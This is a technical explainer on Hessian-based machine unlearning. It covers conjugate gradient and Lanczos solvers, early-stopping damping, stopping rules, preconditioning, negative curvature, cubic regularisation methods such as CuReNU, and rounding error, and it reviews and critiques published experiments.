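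Conjugate gradient provides the same estimate with almost no extra computation, because its step lengths α_j and coefficients β_j determine T_k. The diagonal entries are 1/α_j + β_{j−1}/α_{j−1} (the first is 1/α₁), and the entries beside the diagonal are √β_j/α_j. One can run 20 iterations, inspect the eigenvalues of T₂₀, and use the bound for separate eigenvalues to judge whether the solve will finish within the allowed number of iterations.

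### Stopping early acts as damping

When the budget runs out first, the result is still a usable weight change, but some directions are less complete than others. The natural comparison is with damping. Along an eigenvector of the undamped H with eigenvalue λ, damping takes a fraction λ/(λ + γ) of the full step. Conjugate gradient, after k iterations, takes a fraction 1 − π(λ). Since π equals 1 at zero and vanishes at the eigenvalues θ₁, …, θ_k of T_k, the fraction is

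1 − (1 − λ/θ₁)(1 − λ/θ₂) … (1 − λ/θ_k)

For a very small λ this is about λ(1/θ₁ + … + 1/θ_k), while the damping fraction is about λ/γ. In the flattest directions, k iterations therefore have the same effect as damping of

γ_hidden = 1/(1/θ₁ + … + 1/θ_k)

In the example, with no explicit damping, γ_hidden is 37 after one iteration and 4.83 after two. The next table compares the fraction of the full step taken along each eigenvector with the fraction under ordinary damping of the same strength.

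| Method | λ = 100 | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 iteration | 2.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Damping of 37 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 iterations | 0.92 | 1.87 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Damping of 4.83 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 3 iterations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |

Damping and stopping conjugate gradient early both shrink the step most where the curvature is lowest. However, conjugate gradient can also overshoot, which damping never does. After two iterations, it has gone almost twice as far as it should along the middle eigenvector. Stopping there would make the unlearning step too short in one direction and too long in another, and no value of the damping parameter γ would reproduce that step.

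The total length of the update x always grows with k. Each search direction is a sum of the residuals so far, all with positive coefficients, and the residuals are perpendicular to one another. Any two search directions therefore make an angle of less than 90°, and since every α is positive, each move lengthens x, just as lowering γ lengthens a damped step. Stopping early therefore always leaves the weights closer to the original model than the full solution would. This limits the harm from a bad solve, but it can leave much of the removal undone.

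Statisticians often stop iterative methods early on purpose. In *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression*, Hucker, Reiß and Stark (2025) compared conjugate gradient for linear regression with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. After time t, gradient flow leaves a fraction e^(−tλ) of the component with eigenvalue λ unfinished. They proved that the prediction error of conjugate gradient after any number of iterations is at most a constant times that of gradient flow stopped at a matching time. The constant depends on how the eigenvalues are distributed. So conjugate gradient, stopped at the best iteration, predicts as well as the best amount of damping (called ridge regression in this setting), up to a constant factor. In a simulation and on a real dataset, the errors of the methods also followed similar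 paths.

The matching time depends on the data, because the polynomial that conjugate gradient applies depends on g. The same k therefore gives different hidden damping for different forget sets. This dependence also makes it less reliable to add several requests' gradients and solve once, because ten iterations on g₁ + g₂ generally don't give the sum of the results from ten iterations on each. Gradient descent with a fixed step size and number of steps does give that sum, since it applies the same polynomial to every g.

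*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2025) shows that truncating a Neumann series after k steps of size η adds hidden damping of about 1/(ηk). The paper requires η to be below one over the largest damped eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 200, the hidden damping after 1,000 steps is at least 0.2, which is 20 times an explicit damping γ of 0.01. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 20,000 steps. Conjugate gradient's hidden damping falls faster, roughly as 1/k² when the eigenvalues fill the range down to zero without gaps.

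Hidden damping is less clearly helpful in unlearning than in regression. Regression aims to recover the true coefficients from noisy data, so shrinking the noisiest components helps. Unlearning aims to reproduce the retrained model, including its noise. However, retraining also stops after a limited number of gradient steps, so it doesn't fully fit the flattest directions either. Wang and colleagues therefore derive their explicit damping from the training run. They divide training into segments and set γ to 1/(learning rate × number of steps in a segment), averaged across segments. For their classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), this gave 0.0052. This value is better justified than a round number like 0.01, but the solver has to run close to convergence to apply it, because stopping early adds an unknown amount of damping.

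### When to stop

Many programs stop when the length of the residual r falls below some fraction of the length of g. But the error in the weights is H⁻¹r, so a small residual in a flat direction can mean a large error.

Suppose H has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, and g = (1, 0.01) in the corresponding eigenbasis. The exact solution of Hx = g is (0.01, 1). Starting from zero, one iteration of conjugate gradient gives x ≈ (0.0100, 0.0001) and a residual with 1% of the norm of g. A solver with a 1% residual tolerance could stop here and report convergence, although 99.99% of the weight change is missing and the relative error in the energy norm is 71%.

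These three measures differ in how much they count error in low-curvature directions. The squared length of the residual multiplies each squared error component by λ², the squared energy norm multiplies it by λ, and the squared distance to the solution counts all components equally. Chen bounds the energy-norm error between ‖r‖/√λ_max and ‖r‖/√λ_min. The relative error in the weights can be up to κ times the relative residual, so to guarantee an error of 1% at κ = 20,001, the residual must fall to about 0.00005% of g.

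A better rule uses the energy norm of the error, because its decrease can be measured exactly. Each iteration reduces the squared energy-norm error by α rᵀr, where r is the residual at the start of the iteration, and the program already computes both α and rᵀr. Chen recommends running a few more iterations and using the total decrease over them to estimate the error before they began. This estimate is always too low because it leaves out the error that remains. In the three-eigenvalue example, looking one iteration ahead after the first iteration gives an estimate of 0.32 for a squared error of 1.03. When convergence is slow, looking ten iterations ahead is safer than looking one ahead.

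This stopping rule compares the fall over the last ten iterations with the total fall since the start. If the ratio drops below 1%, the energy-norm error ten iterations earlier was probably about 10% or less, because the ratio is based on squared errors. For an error of 1%, the ratio has to drop below 0.01%. In the two-eigenvalue example, the second iteration accounts for half of the total fall, so the rule would not accept the first iterate as a solution.

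Even the energy norm gives little weight to the flattest directions, so the length of x is worth recording too. The length can only grow, and if it is still growing steadily, a substantial part of the step is probably missing. The most direct check is to add the current x to a copy of the weights every ten iterations or so and measure the loss on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. If both losses have levelled off, further iterations may still move the weights but are unlikely to change how the model performs on those examples.

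### Solver error and other errors

Reducing the solver error well below the other errors in an unlearning step is a waste of computation. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, worked out this balance for models such as logistic regression. They asked how far the influence computed from n training examples is from the value that unlimited data would give. Their bound on the total squared error has the form

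8ε + C p\*²/n

where ε is the solver's squared energy-norm error, C collects problem constants and logarithms, and p\* is an effective number of parameters. Once 8ε is smaller than the second term, more iterations barely improve the total.

They then counted how many Hessian-vector products on single examples each solver needs. The table leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Solver | To bring the solver error to ε | To bring the total error to ε |
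|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | n√κ | κ^(3/2) p\*²/ε |
| Stochastic gradient descent | σ²/ε + κ | σ²/ε + κ |
| SVRG | n + κ | κ(1 + p\*²/ε) |

Stochastic gradient descent uses one random example per step, and σ² measures the resulting noise. SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient) also samples single examples, but corrects their gradients with an occasional pass over all the data. With n = 50,000 and κ = 10,000, the first column comes to 5 million products for conjugate gradient and 60,000 for SVRG. Conjugate gradient needs more because each iteration uses every example. It may need fewer than 5 million in practice, since the formula uses the worst-case bound and ignores any benefit from separate eigenvalues.

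The methods rank differently in the second column. SVRG reaches a precise solution much faster than plain stochastic gradient descent, but a small total error also requires many training examples, and SVRG's computation then grows as 1/ε, as it does for stochastic gradient descent. Most of SVRG's advantage disappears because the extra precision is smaller than the error from having limited data.

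Fisher and colleagues tested this on two small language models, running each solver for 50 passes through the data. They fine-tuned BART-base to answer questions and DistilGPT-2 to continue text, and used the largest training sets, of 5,000 and 2,000 examples, as stand-ins for unlimited data. They measured errors in the predicted effect on test loss rather than in the weights, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. SVRG was no more accurate than plain stochastic gradient descent, as expected from the theory, and conjugate gradient was about as accurate as both with a large budget. The error on question answering fell about tenfold as the training set grew from 40 to 300 examples, but the error on text continuation was noisy and hardly depended on the size of the training set.

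For unlearning, sampling error takes the place of the second error term, Fisher and colleagues' statistical error. The retrained model comes from the actual retain set, so this error arises only when the Hessian-vector products use a sample of that set. The solver then converges towards the exact answer for the sample's Hessian instead of the full retain set's. The error of the quadratic approximation plays a similar role.

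A reasonable rule is to estimate the other errors first and stop when the solver error is perhaps a third of the largest of them. Solving the same system with two different samples of the data roughly estimates the sampling error. If the two solutions differ by 30% in the energy norm, a solver error of 10% is small enough. At κ = 10,000, the worst-case bound gives 150 iterations for a 10% error and 265 for 1%, so the computation for the extra 115 iterations would be better used on a larger sample.

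### Preconditioning

If the solver is the largest source of error and the compute budget doesn't allow enough iterations, a preconditioner can make the system easier to solve. A preconditioner M is a matrix that resembles H but is easy to invert. Multiplying both sides of Hx = g by M⁻¹ gives M⁻¹Hx = M⁻¹g, which has the same solution. The speed of convergence then depends on the eigenvalues of M⁻¹H, which would all equal 1 if M were exactly H.

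Even a crude approximation M of H helps a lot. If H has eigenvalues 100, 10 and 1, and M has the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues 80, 12 and 1, then M⁻¹H has eigenvalues 1.25, 0.83 and 1, and the condition number falls from 100 to 1.5. For a large matrix with the same range of eigenvalues, the bound on the number of iterations needed for 1% error falls from 27 to 3.

Preconditioning adds one line to each conjugate gradient iteration, which computes z = M⁻¹r. The method then uses rᵀz in place of rᵀr for α and β, and z in place of r in the new search direction. The first direction is M⁻¹g instead of g. Stopping early still leaves a partial step, but the directions that converge slowest are now those where M approximates H poorly, instead of simply those with low curvature.

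Wang and colleagues applied preconditioning to the Neumann series in an algorithm they call ASTRA. Their preconditioner P comes from EK-FAC, an approximation to the Gauss-Newton matrix that treats each layer of the network separately and is cheap to invert. Each iteration draws a new batch of training examples and updates x by

x ← x − η (P + γ̃I)⁻¹ [(G_B + γI)x − g]

where G_B is the Gauss-Newton matrix of the batch, η is the step size, and γ̃ is the damping of the preconditioner. The bracket is the negative of the residual, estimated from the batch. Starting from zero with η = 1 and γ̃ = γ, the first update gives exactly the answer that EK-FAC alone would give. ASTRA starts from that answer, and its later iterations correct the errors caused by EK-FAC's simplifications. Wang and colleagues built on the Neumann series because it tolerates these changing batches.

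ASTRA needed 200 iterations on most tasks and 300 for GPT-2, while an ordinary sampled Neumann series can take thousands (Koh and Liang used 5,000). The total work was also modest, at about eight passes through the 6,144 training examples for the digit classifier (200 batches of 256) and about one pass through the fine-tuning data for GPT-2 (300 batches of 16 sequences). Computing the preconditioner adds to this, but the same one can be used for every g as long as the model doesn't change.

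ASTRA was also easier to tune. Its best step size was 0.01 in all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared it directly with the plain series, whose best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1.

The tests concerned data attribution, which means predicting how a model's outputs depend on its training examples. Here g was the gradient of a measurement on one test example, such as the margin by which the model preferred the correct class. Wang and colleagues retrained each model on 100 random halves of its training data, 10 to 100 times per half to average out randomness, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging its predictions over several independently trained models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional image network, where averaged predictions scored 0.6 for ASTRA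 and 0.25 for EK-FAC alone. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, much of the benefit appeared only after averaging over models, probably because randomness in training had caused more error than the solver.

The results are good evidence that preconditioning produces a more accurate inverse-Hessian-vector product, but they don't establish how much closer the unlearned model would be to a retrained one, because none of the experiments involved adding x to the weights to remove data. A rank correlation also stays the same if every prediction is twice as large as it should be, but an unlearning step twice the right length could ruin the model.

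Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the solution x matter, which helps in deciding when to stop. They ran ASTRA and the plain series on MNIST and FashionMNIST with light damping of 0.0001. At successive points in each run, they kept only the part of x along eigenvectors whose EK-FAC eigenvalues exceeded a threshold, and scored the predictions again. They used thresholds from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Keeping only high-curvature directions clearly lowered the scores. In the plain series, those directions converged first, and the scores kept rising for a long time as the flatter directions converged. The heavier damping in the main experiments would have reduced this effect because it suppresses the flat directions.

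Fisher and colleagues' language-model results seem to suggest the opposite. With 200 or fewer training examples, their most accurate method was the low-rank one of Schioppa and colleagues, which drops the flat directions entirely. This is probably because the two groups had different targets. Fisher and colleagues wanted the influence that unlimited data would give, and in a small sample the flat directions are mostly noise. Wang and colleagues wanted to predict the result of retraining on a particular set of examples, which is much closer to the aim of unlearning. For that purpose the flat directions matter, and a solver that stops when the residual is small can omit most of them.

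## Flat directions, negative curvature and rounding error

The flat directions of the loss help to predict what retraining would do, but an unlearning step is also most likely to go wrong along them. The step divides the gradient component along each Hessian eigenvector by the curvature λ, so a λ close to zero turns a small component into a large weight change, and a negative λ moves the weights towards higher loss. Trained networks usually have both near-zero and negative eigenvalues.

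### The eigenvalues of a trained network

Researchers estimate the eigenvalues of a large Hessian with stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which runs Lanczos from random starting vectors and combines the eigenvalues of the resulting tridiagonal matrices. They typically find a huge cluster around zero and a few much larger outliers. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (2024) shows this pattern in three small image classifiers with 20,000 to 300,000 weights, and notes that gradients tend to lie mostly along the outlier eigenvectors. Bui and colleagues found many zero and near-zero eigenvalues in a convolutional network with 20,728 weights. The rank of its Hessian fell during training, so training a network longer may bring its Hessian closer to having no inverse.

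Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, computed separate spectra for the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian and the part that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs. On the training data, the outliers came from the Gauss-Newton part, while the cluster around zero came mostly from the output-curvature part. With a convex loss, any negative eigenvalues must also come from the output-curvature part.

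The Hessians of language models also have negative eigenvalues. Bui and colleagues found some in Llama-2 after fine-tuning it on invented facts. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found very large ones in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. However, they measured the loss on Wikipedia text and did not know how much of it the model had been trained on. An unlearning step uses the training loss, which should be closer to a minimum.

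Small samples can exaggerate negative curvature. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) measured a language model's Hessian on 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the training data. As the sample shrank, the largest eigenvalue and the share of negative curvature both grew. Bui and colleagues averaged the Llama-2 spectra of ten batches of eight examples, which reduces random variation but not this bias. Granziol and Juarev saw little change in a model with 160 million weights when they used 30 times as much data, but their smaller sample already had 1,000 examples.

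Some negative eigenvalues are too small to distinguish from zero. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) counts an eigenvalue as meaningfully negative only if its size exceeds 0.1% of the largest eigenvalue. This rule is sensible for describing a spectrum but not for choosing damping. If the largest eigenvalue is 200, an eigenvalue of −0.1 is too small to count, but damping of γ = 0.01 would only raise it to −0.09.

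### How flat directions inflate the step

If uᵢ is the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, the squared length of the damped unlearning step is

‖Δ‖² = Σ (uᵢᵀg)² / (λᵢ + γ)²

The numerator is the squared component of the gradient along uᵢ. Suppose g has a component of 0.1 along an eigenvector with λ = 10, and components of 0.00001 along each of a million directions with λ = 0. The million small components together have a length of 0.01, so they make up 1% of the gradient's squared length. With γ = 0.001, the step is 0.01 long along the steep direction and 10 long along the flat directions, so almost all of the weight change comes from the small components.

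More damping shortens the flat part but also removes some of the step that the solver was meant to compute:

| Damping γ | Length of the flat part | Fraction of the step kept at λ = 1 | At λ = 0.1 | At λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Which row gives the best compromise depends on how far the quadratic approximation holds. The pseudo-inverse doesn't avoid the problem, because it ignores only the directions where λ is exactly zero and inverts every other eigenvalue. It multiplies the gradient by a million in a direction where λ is 0.000001.

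If H has no negative eigenvalues, the step is at most ‖g‖/γ long. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) describes γ = 0.01 as common and uses a similar bound, ‖g‖²/γ, to keep a quantity in its update below 1. With that γ, the bound guarantees this only for examples whose gradient norms are below 0.1. Examples that the model fits badly tend to have long gradients, even when the average gradient is near zero, so the short gradients that the paper predicts for a well-trained model aren't guaranteed for every example.

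### When conjugate gradient meets negative curvature

Conjugate gradient's step length, α = rᵀr / pᵀHp, minimizes the quadratic ½xᵀHx − gᵀx along the search direction p only if pᵀHp is positive. If pᵀHp is zero, the quadratic is linear along p and the formula divides by zero. If pᵀHp is negative, the quadratic curves downward along p and α is negative, so x moves backwards to the maximum along that line.

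Let H be diagonal with entries 10 and −1, and let g = (1, 1). In the first iteration pᵀHp = 9, so the negative curvature goes undetected. The solution becomes (0.22, 0.22) and the quadratic falls from 0 to −0.22. The second direction is (0.27, 2.72), where pᵀHp = −6.6. Continuing despite the negative sign gives α = −0.45 and x = (0.10, −1.00), which solves Hx = g exactly but raises the quadratic to 0.45. If the quadratic models the retain set's loss, this fully converged step gives a higher modelled loss than taking no step.

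A more accurate solver can't fix negative curvature, because the solution of Hx = g is then a saddle point of a quadratic that has no minimum. *A Newton-MR algorithm with complexity guarantees for nonconvex smooth unconstrained optimization* (Liu and Roosta, 2022) points out that the usual combination of Newton's method and conjugate gradient has no convergence guarantee when the Hessian is singular or has negative eigenvalues. The four common remedies each change the problem in a different way.

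**Stopping** means returning the current x as soon as pᵀHp is not positive. H stays the same, but the solution is limited to the subspace built so far, and the iteration count depends on the curvature rather than the user's setting. If the first direction has negative curvature, x is still zero and the program needs a fallback, such as a short step along g. A solve that ends after ten iterations may never reach a direction of negative curvature, so positive values of pᵀHp don't prove that H is positive definite.

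**Damping** replaces H with H + γI, and γ must be well above the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. Damping that almost cancels a negative eigenvalue is worse than none, because it makes the step very large. In the example, γ = 1.01 gives a step of about (0.09, 100), and γ = 0.99 gives (0.09, −100).

The Gauss-Newton matrix omits the part of the Hessian that produces the negative eigenvalues. The solver then computes the step as if the network's outputs were linear in the weights. In Papyan's measurements, this omission preserves the outlier eigenvalues but changes much of the cluster around zero. The system still needs damping.

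**MINRES** leaves H unchanged and finds the x in the Krylov subspace that minimises the residual, ‖g − Hx‖. *Inexact Newton-type Methods for Optimisation with Nonnegativity Constraints* (2024) explains that this minimum exists even when H has negative eigenvalues, whereas the quadratic that conjugate gradient minimises may have no minimum. But if H is also invertible, MINRES converges to the same saddle point of that quadratic.

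| Method | Step | Value of the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient, no sign check | (0.10, −1.00) | 0.45 |
| Stop at the first negative pᵀHp | (0.22, 0.22) | −0.22 |
| Damping of 2 | (0.08, 1.00) | −1.55 |
| Gauss-Newton, damping of 2 | (0.08, 0.50) | −0.67 |
| MINRES, run to convergence | (0.10, −1.00) | 0.45 |

(The Gauss-Newton row assumes that its eigenvalues are 10 and 0.)

MINRES therefore suits unlearning only if it too stops in time. Liu and Roosta (2022) proved in *MINRES* that the method can detect negative curvature as it runs, without extra Hessian-vector products. *Complexity Guarantees for Nonconvex Newton-MR Under Inexact Hessian Information* (2023) adds a stricter test that also ends the solve once the subspace contains directions of small positive curvature. For unlearning, this test would also limit the exploding step, but its tolerance is another setting to choose.

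A short Lanczos run on the undamped Hessian gives a starting point for γ. The run's estimate of the lowest eigenvalue is never below the true value, so γ should be well above the estimate's magnitude. The user can then reuse the stored basis to compare larger values of γ by their effect on the retain set's loss.

### Letting the length of the step choose the damping

The lowest value in the table does not mark the best step. Along the second axis the quadratic falls forever, and the real loss does not. The quadratic describes the loss well only near the trained weights, so a longer step deserves less trust. Cubic regularisation builds this in. Suppose the Hessian changes by at most M times the distance moved. (Bui and colleagues call this constant L.) The retain set's loss then never exceeds

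L_r(w\*) + g_rᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀH_rΔ + (M/6)‖Δ‖³

and the step that minimises this upper bound satisfies

(H_r + γI)Δ = −g_r, with γ = (M/2)‖Δ‖

This is an ordinary damped Newton step whose damping γ is proportional to the step's length. Since increasing γ also shortens the step, the method solves for the value of γ that matches the length of the step it produces. With M = 5, the two-eigenvalue example gives γ ≈ 2.16 and a step of (0.08, 0.86).

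Bui and colleagues call the method CuReNU. It starts from the smallest γ that makes the matrix positive definite, solves for the step, compares its length with 2γ/M and corrects γ by Newton's root-finding method. They tested it on the 20,728-weight network, which classifies clothing images from FashionMNIST. Averaged over three runs, removing one of the ten classes gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy on forget set | On retain set | On test set | Length of step |
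|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 89.9% | 88.4% | |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 91.2% | 81.3% | |
| Pseudo-inverse | 1.4% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 3,709 |
| Damping of 0.001 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 9.3% | 839 |
| CuReNU | 1.4% | 88.7% | 79.2% | 0.36 |
| CuReNUS (sampled version) | 0.1% | 90.9% | 81.0% | 0.38 |

The pseudo-inverse and lightly damped steps left models that did no better than guessing among ten classes, so they forgot the class only by losing everything else they had learned. The same happened when Bui and colleagues removed a random 80% of the training data. Test accuracy fell to 9.5% with the pseudo-inverse and 8.9% with damping of 0.001, compared with 85.2% for CuReNU and 84.9% for retraining. This second test is less informative about forgetting because the original model was already within four points of the retrained one on every set.

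The lengths varied widely between runs (3,709 ± 3,365 and 839 ± 743). The conference paper reports them for class removal, but the preprint, *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024), reports identical numbers for random removal, so it is unclear which experiment they belong to.

### Was damping of 0.001 a fair baseline?

Damping of 0.001 was a weak baseline. Bui and colleagues used M = 5 for this network, so a CuReNU step of length 0.36 is the same step that ordinary damped Newton would take with γ ≈ 0.9. The experiment therefore compares damping of 0.001 with damping about 900 times as strong. It shows that 0.001 is far too weak, but not that damping itself fails. Bui and colleagues tuned the learning rate for several rival methods, but used damping of 0.001 "by default" and reported no other value.

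Negative curvature may have made the baseline worse. If H_r had no negative eigenvalues, raising γ from 0.001 to 0.9 could shorten each component at most 900-fold, so a step of length 839 would still be at least about 0.93 long, not 0.36. An eigenvalue near −0.001 could explain the difference, because damping of 0.001 would almost cancel it. Stronger damping than the formula implies could also explain it. The printed algorithm converts γ to a length as γ/(2M), whereas the formula gives 2γ/M, and the algorithm's conversion would make γ 3.6 instead of 0.9.

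The cubic term's main advantage is that it adapts γ to each request, although M must now be chosen instead. Bui and colleagues chose M separately for each dataset, from 5 for FashionMNIST to 400 for the invented facts. But errors in M matter less than errors in γ. Where the loss is nearly flat, γ‖Δ‖ ≈ ‖g‖, which together with γ = (M/2)‖Δ‖ gives γ ≈ √(M‖g‖/2). An M that is 100 times too large therefore makes γ only ten times too large. This fits their finding that results hardly changed across a range of M. In that test they put the smallest valid M for CuReNU at about 70, so the value of 5 in the main FashionMNIST experiment may not have given a true upper bound on the loss.

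CuReNU is not practical as implemented. It took 6,355 seconds, compared with 61 seconds for retraining, because it formed and factorised the whole Hessian.

### The sampled version and its results on Llama-2

CuReNUS avoids forming the Hessian by using small batches and Hessian-vector products. Each round draws one batch of retained examples for the gradient and another for the Hessian, adds a little random noise to the gradient, and minimises the cubic model with a few inner steps of gradient descent, starting from Δ = 0. It then adds the resulting Δ to the weights. Bui and colleagues ran 10 or 20 rounds of 5 inner steps each, and found 5 to 10 inner steps sufficient in most experiments.

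Anyone implementing it should derive the inner update from the cubic model:

Δ ← Δ − η [g + HΔ + (M/2)‖Δ‖Δ]

The equation in the main text omits the last term, so it describes gradient descent on the unregularised quadratic. The algorithm in the appendix includes the term but with M in place of M/2, probably because the preprint writes the cubic term as M/3 times ‖Δ‖³, whose gradient is M‖Δ‖Δ. The algorithm for CuReNU also adds a step that the paper's formula subtracts.

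With so few inner steps, the cubic term matters little. For FashionMNIST, where η was 0.01, stopping after k = 5 steps adds implicit damping of about 1/(ηk) = 20, compared with 0.9 from the cubic term. Each round completes 5% of the batch's Newton step along an eigenvector with λ = 1. CuReNUS is close to ordinary training on retained data unless the gradient is large enough to trigger a separate rule, which takes one step in the negative gradient direction.

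That makes CuReNUS's forgetting surprising. Five full passes of gradient descent on the retain set left 84.7% accuracy on the removed class, while CuReNUS left 0.1% after 20 small batches. A possible reason appears in an appendix, where Bui and colleagues report that subtracting a small multiple of the forget set's gradient helps the model leave its original solution. They don't say which experiments included this step. If the reported ones did, raising the loss on the forget set directly may account for much of the forgetting. GDiff, a simple baseline that does this without any Hessian, reached 5.5% accuracy on the removed class and 80.2% on the test set. Running CuReNUS with its Hessian-vector products switched off would help test this explanation.

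For Llama-2, which has about 6.7 billion weights, Bui and colleagues mostly used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. The adapters had 2.1 million weights. They fine-tuned the adapters on TOFU, a set of 4,000 invented question-and-answer pairs, and then removed 400 pairs in five rounds. "Retraining" meant repeating the fine-tuning without those pairs. ROUGE measures how closely a model's answers match the reference answers, and the combined score is 1 when the model's ROUGE scores match the retrained model's on all three sets.

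| Model (with adapters) | ROUGE on forget set | On retain set | On test set | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.625 | 0.587 | 0.716 | 0.71 |
| Retrained | 0.390 | 0.573 | 0.731 | 1.00 |
| CuReNUS | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.706 | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.640 | 0.72 |

SCRUB is a first-order method that pushes the model's outputs away from the original's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. CuReNUS came closer than SCRUB to matching retraining on the forget set but lost more performance on the retain set. It took 340 seconds per request, compared with 901 for retraining and 179 for SCRUB, and needed a third more memory than retraining.

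CuReNUS does less well against a membership inference attack, which predicts whether an example was in the training data. When the comparison examples resembled the forget set, the attack scored (50 is chance) 99.0 on the original model, 97.5 after CuReNUS and 63.7 after retraining. Although the model's answers had changed, it still carried clear traces of the removed examples.

The adapters also made the task easier. In a single run that fine-tuned all of Llama-2's weights, CuReNUS lowered forget-set ROUGE from 0.692 to 0.561, while retraining reached 0.399. Its combined score was 0.60, below the 0.67 of the model before unlearning. CuReNUS did better on a news classifier with adapters. After it removed one of four topics, accuracy was 4.0% on that topic and 90.0% on the rest, compared with 0% and 95.2% after retraining. CuReNUS took 85 seconds per request and retraining took 4,792. The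 first-order method DELETE reached 0% and 93.5% in 134 seconds.

### Solving the cubic problem in a Krylov subspace

Gradient descent is not the best use of five Hessian-vector products. Carmon and Duchi (2018), in *Analysis of Krylov Subspace Solutions of Regularized Nonconvex Quadratic Problems*, analysed a method that builds a Lanczos basis and minimises the cubic model inside it. Writing Δ = V_k c turns the problem into one with k unknowns:

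minimise ‖g‖c₁ + ½cᵀT_k c + (M/6)‖c‖³

The basis vectors are orthonormal, so Δ and c have the same length and the cubic term keeps its form. As with ordinary damping, trying another γ involves only the small matrix T_k + γI. Negative eigenvalues are not a problem because γ increases until this matrix is positive definite.

Carmon and Duchi proved that after k iterations, the gap between the subspace solution's value and the true minimum is at most 36 e^(−4k/√κ) times the initial gap, where κ is the condition number of H + γI at the final γ. If the eigenvalues ranged from 0 to 100 and γ were 0.9, κ would be about 112, and 20 iterations would bring the gap below 2% of its initial value. A second bound shrinks roughly as 1/k² and applies even when κ is very large. The known rate for gradient descent on the cubic problem is about 1/k.

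CuReNUS could use this solver without other changes. The gradient descent iterates all lie in the Krylov subspace that Lanczos searches, so five Lanczos steps on the same batch would always reach a value of the cubic model at least as low as five gradient descent steps would. The cubic term would also matter more, because the solver would stop closer to the minimizer. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) uses a Lanczos solver of this kind to train networks, and adds basis vectors until the gradient of the cubic model is small compared with both the original gradient and the step.

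The method can fail if g has no component along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. The Krylov subspace then never contains that direction, though the best step may include it. Carmon and Duchi solve this by adding a random vector to the starting set or to g, and CuReNUS perturbs its gradient for the same reason. Rounding error usually introduces a small component too, but relying on it would be slow.

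### Rounding error

Lanczos orthogonalizes each new vector against only the last two basis vectors, so rounding error leaves small components along the older ones. Repeated multiplication by H magnifies their parts along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, until new basis vectors are no longer orthogonal to the older ones.

Chris Paige showed in the 1970s that the basis loses orthogonality only towards eigenvectors that Lanczos has already nearly found. *A simple stability analysis of the Lanczos algorithm in finite precision arithmetic* (2026) illustrates this with a single-precision run. The estimate of the largest eigenvalue became as accurate as the arithmetic allowed around iteration 13, and the loss of orthogonality then grew until the basis vectors were no longer close to orthogonal.

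After that, Lanczos finds the same eigenvalue again. Chen calls the duplicates in T_k ghost eigenvalues. Each one uses up an iteration, so convergence slows but doesn't usually fail. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (2021) notes that matrices without isolated eigenvalues are barely affected when k is small, but neural network Hessians do have isolated eigenvalues.

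Conjugate gradient has the same delay because its residuals are rescaled Lanczos vectors. *Numerically Stable Recurrence Relations for the Communication Hiding Pipelined Conjugate Gradient Method* (2019) reports the delay in both the true residual and the residual that the program updates. A solver that runs to a tolerance will therefore take longer, while one that runs for a fixed number of iterations k will return a less converged step.

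The standard remedy is reorthogonalisation, which subtracts from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones. The arithmetic takes little time compared with a Hessian-vector product. Granziol and Juarev timed eight reorthogonalised steps on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and everything other than the Hessian-vector products added only 1.8% to the time. The obstacle is the memory needed to store all k vectors, which conjugate gradient otherwise doesn't have to keep. *HessFormer* (2025) was limited to ten Lanczos iterations on a model with 70 billion weights because ghost eigenvalues appeared beyond that. Granziol and Juarev also stopped at ten on the 120-billion-weight model, where they had no room to store the basis.

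Low-precision arithmetic adds error to Hessian-vector products. Granziol and Juarev estimated each product from the difference between two gradients, a method that works well when a model's weights are spread over many processors. For a vector of length 1, they put the typical error at about 0.00001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.01 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training. Damping of γ = 0.01 changes the product by 0.01, so in bfloat16 the error is about as large as the damping. This makes flat directions indistinguishable from those with slightly negative curvature. Automatic differentiation avoids the subtraction but still rounds every operation. It is safer to compute the products in 32-bit arithmetic or use much stronger damping.

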